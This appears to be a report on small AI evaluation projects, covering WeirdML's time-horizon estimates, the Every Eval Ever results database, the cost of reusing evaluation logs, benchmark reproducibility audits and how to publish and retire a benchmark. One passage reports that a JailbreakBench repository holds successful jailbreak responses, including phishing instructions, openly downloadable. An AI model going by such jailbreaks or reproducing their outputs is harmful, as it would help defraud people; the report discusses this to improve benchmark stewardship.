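Each of the four models estimated how long a median AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each of the 17 tasks. The prompts included the task, the working conditions and examples of programs that had reached various scores. The estimates still differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

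Ihle then counted every WeirdML run as a pass or a fail at each of the five score levels, and fitted a logistic curve for each tested model. Such a curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the estimated time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If k is 1, a model succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks three times as long as its horizon.

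With five runs per task, each tested model has 17 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 1,700 data points, but they all come from the same 17 tasks. Treating them as independent would have made the results look far too precise. Ihle instead drew 17 tasks at random, allowing repeats, refitted the curve, and repeated this 5,000 times. The resulting interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 21.6 to 62.4 hours around an estimate of 37.7.

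The horizon rose across ten successive record holders, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8 months).

Ihle had made his own estimates for three of the tasks before looking at the AI estimates. The AI estimates were about three times as high as his at the 25% level and eight times as high at the 95% level. Adjusting all the estimates to match his would lower the horizons by the same factors, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 5 to 13 hours. The doubling time would rise to 5.7 months.

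If the AI estimates were all too high by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changed because the gap between the AI estimates and Ihle's was larger at the higher score levels, which matter more for the stronger models. As Ihle says, the trend is still much more reliable than the horizons in hours. His own estimates are also guesses, and he designed the tasks, so nobody knows which set is closer to the truth.

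The method has another weakness. Ihle fitted separate curves for GPT-5 at low, medium and high score levels, and the horizon was shorter at the higher levels. The three horizons should agree if the time a task takes a person is a good measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Adjusting the estimates to match his own made the disagreement worse.

Ihle considers his result fairly consistent with METR's doubling times of about seven months over the long run and four months since spring 2024. His main interval includes four months but not seven, and his adjusted interval, 4.4 to 6.8 months, includes neither. But the two projects cover different periods and tasks, and it is still useful to have a similar growth rate from a separate benchmark.

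The analysis needed no new benchmark runs, because Ihle had kept the old ones. He published the code and results, and Claude Code wrote most of the analysis code for him to review. However, Ihle was reusing his own data while his project was still active. WeirdML is good evidence that a project can stay small and be useful, but we can't conclude from it that anyone else would continue the work if he stopped.

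### Every Eval Ever

Anyone who finds an old score usually needs to know how it was produced. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU knowledge test because the evaluation harnesses differed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a shared format for results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the format in February 2026 (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*).

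Each record is a structured text file describing one run. It lists the evaluator, the model, the service or software that ran the model, the settings and the scores. It also specifies whether a high score is good, since 0.31 would be good on some measures of toxic language but poor on a programming test. An optional second file holds every prompt and answer, including an agent's tool calls.

Free software converts logs from three common harnesses, including Inspect, into this format. Contributors submit the files to a public database, which automatically checks them for missing fields and formatting errors. Nobody can change a record after the maintainers accept it, so they handle errors by issuing corrections and retractions. If two evaluators report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

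By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Many of these records are incomplete. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature setting. The service or software that ran the model was missing or marked unknown in 98% of all rows. A small project can record both details during the run with almost no effort, but may be unable to recover them a year later.

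Batzner and colleagues also used stored records to check old results. They reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, the Stanford suite, and compared every answer's score with the official one. On one test, both runs followed the same recipe but contained different questions, because an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Readers who saw only the final score would have concluded that the model was bad, but the empty answers in the log mean that the test had probably not worked.

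Researchers can also use stored results to answer new questions after a project stops testing. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused new model evaluations by April 2026 to work on reliability. Batzner and colleagues used its published results to compare two scaffolds on one benchmark. Claude Code was cheaper than the other scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1, but it was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other.

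### What reuse saves

Hugging Face complains that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same evaluation. Sharing the log would spread the cost:

cost per use = (cost of the run + cost of documenting it + cost of each reuser's checks) ÷ number of uses

One PaperBench run costs about $9,500. If the group that ran it spends ten hours documenting it, and a second group spends six hours checking it before reusing it, the total at $50 an hour for labor is about $10,300, or $5,150 per use. That saves the two groups $8,700 compared with running the test twice. With three reusers, each spending six hours on checks, the cost per use falls to $2,725.

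Nobody can be sure in advance that anyone will reuse a log. In this example, documentation costs $500 and saves someone who reuses the log $9,200, so documenting the run is worthwhile if the chance of one reuse is above about 5%.

Reuse saves less when a test is cheap. Someone who reuses the $576 evaluation from the earlier example saves only $276 after the cost of checking it, so it takes two reuses to recover the cost of documenting it. A reliability panel costs about $10 in API use, so running the items again is far cheaper than checking somebody else's log. The valuable part of a panel is the human work. At a minute each, labelling all 1,190 records would take about 20 hours, or $1,000 at the same rate. Small projects should therefore take special care to publish their labels and the reasons for them.

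Reusing results helps only people who need the same model tested under the same settings. According to Hugging Face's own figures, running only the tasks of medium difficulty in agentic tests saves at least as much money as using each expensive run twice. For these tests, the figures therefore don't support its claim that using each run twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. Three of the four people who wrote the article also work on Every Eval Ever, which may explain some of their enthusiasm for reuse. Reuse and shortening can be combined, and sharing results is one of the few ways to save money on benchmarks that nobody knows how to shorten.

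### Whether a failed project leaves a public good

The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation tells donors that even in the worst case, its framework and pilot results "remain a reusable public good". Other grant applications make similar promises. In economics, a public good is something anyone can use without leaving less for others. Open code and data largely fit that definition, although test items lose value as more models train on them. But code and data can fit the definition even if nobody uses them, and donors presumably care whether anyone does.

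The most obvious obstacle to reuse is code that nobody can run. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to use 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers each had up to four hours per repository, and the study kept the better result. Twelve benchmarks ran without changes, nine ran only after repairs, three did not run at all and seven had no public code. Those that worked took about two hours on average. The usual problems were clashing software versions and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine.

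Repairs can also change the test. Six of the repositories had unclear or conflicting requirements for OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. One tester rewrote the calls to the model, while the other added code that translated the old commands into new ones. Both repairs worked, but two groups that fix a benchmark in different ways may unknowingly publish scores that are not comparable.

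These faults were not new. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 well-known AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, while four more had scripts that reproduced only some of them. Chu and colleagues found that code was not significantly more likely to run in late 2024 than in early 2023. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a survey of 672 programming benchmarks, concludes that practice lags behind awareness.

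Working code seems to help a benchmark attract users. In the study by Chu and colleagues, papers whose code ran unmodified received significantly more citations per day than papers without accessible code, while papers whose code needed repairs had no clear advantage. Tidy programming style made no measurable difference. This correlation can't prove that working code attracts users, since careful teams may both write working code and choose better questions, and a citation doesn't mean that anybody ran the test. But it suggests that a maintainer with one free afternoon should use it to get an example running rather than to improve the code's style.

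Benchmarks by well-known researchers also tend to be cited more. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between a benchmark's citations per day and the h-index of its best-known author, which reflects how often other researchers cite that person's papers. An unknown evaluator therefore starts with a disadvantage that good documentation may not remove. When Abbas and colleagues chose evaluations for Inspect Evals, their criteria included existing citations and an origin in a major lab or academic group. Depositing results in a public repository such as Every Eval Ever or OpenEval makes them easier to find. Contributors to Every Eval Ever can also make a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page with a link back to the record, while OpenEval stores results question by question. However, the number of deposits doesn't measure how often people reuse the results.

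People may also duplicate a project because they never heard of it, or because redoing the work looks easier than trusting it. Old results can do harm if readers mistake them for current ones, as could easily have happened with AI Lab Watch without its closing notice. A shared database adds to this risk because a score can stay on display long after anyone is available to explain or correct it. Weak benchmarks can also remain popular for years. *BetterBench* gave MMLU the lowest score of the 24 benchmarks it assessed, yet major developers were still quoting MMLU when they launched new models.

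An abandoned safety project can also leave dangerous material behind. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 model responses to jailbreaks in a repository belonging to JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark. The project had marked 940 as successful, including phishing instructions, and anyone could download them as plain text without an ethical warning. The jailbreaks target old models such as GPT-3.5, so they are probably less useful now, but phishing instructions don't depend on the model that produced them. A warning would not stop a criminal, and once a project closes, nobody is left to decide who should get access.

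The known cases probably make reuse look more common than it is because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. In a hypothetical group of 100 evaluation projects, ten find users. If outsiders hear about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the projects they know about will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. WeirdML, for example, is easy to find because METR and Epoch AI took it up. The audits have the same bias. *BetterBench* favoured commonly used benchmarks, and all 31 benchmarks in the study by Chu and colleagues had papers that appeared in well-known reading lists. Both audits miss private projects that never produced a paper, and the code from those projects is unlikely to be in better condition than that of the audited benchmarks.

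The foundation's promise is believable for a written definition, a set of labelled answers or a log of models that later disappear, but much less so for an unfinished harness. A donor could reasonably ask who would use the pilot results if the project stopped next month, and give the promise little weight if the applicant can't name anyone.

### What to publish first and how to close

Someone whose project may stop at any time should first publish what nobody else could recreate. On the first day, they should publish the definition of the behaviour, a licence and a way to contact the maintainer. After every round of testing, they should add the logs with full model names and settings, then the human labels and any known mistakes. The harness can come after these, because a competent programmer could write a new one. Reuel and colleagues point out that a contact and basic code documentation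 take little time to add.

Publishing the logs also reveals the test items. Epoch AI makes visitors pass a human-verification test before they can open its log viewer, which keeps out many of the automated programs that collect training data. A project that wants to reuse its items can withhold those logs, but should give a trusted person a copy and permission to publish it if the project ends. Otherwise a private test, such as the newer tasks in WeirdML, could be lost when its maintainer is no longer around. Access to logs that contain harmful answers may need to be restricted permanently.

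To keep the harness usable, Chu and colleagues recommend specifying the exact version of every important piece of software, stating the required Python version, explaining the data format and including a small example that runs quickly. They also suggest a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, but only one of the benchmarks they tested offered one. A container can't stop a vendor from changing its API, so the example should include a few saved model answers. A newcomer can then test the grader without an account, even after the model is no longer available.

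Reuel and colleagues say that developers who stop maintaining a benchmark should announce its retirement wherever they officially publish it. For a small project, that means the website, the code repository, the dataset page and any shared database. The notice should appear right above the scores, because many readers won't look at any other page. It might read: "Closed on 1 March 2027. We last tested models in November 2026. These scores apply only to the versions listed, and the July results contain a known grading error." The notice should also link to the logs and explain whether someone else may continue the project under the same name.

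Before closing the code repository to changes, the maintainer should correct any known errors and leave an address for reporting new ones. If a successor changes the items or the grading, the new results should go on a separate page, as with the two versions of WeirdML.

A maintainer who falls ill may never be able to post a closure notice. The simplest protection is to put one on the leaderboard from the start, next to the date of the last run: "If this date is more than six months old, treat the project as closed."
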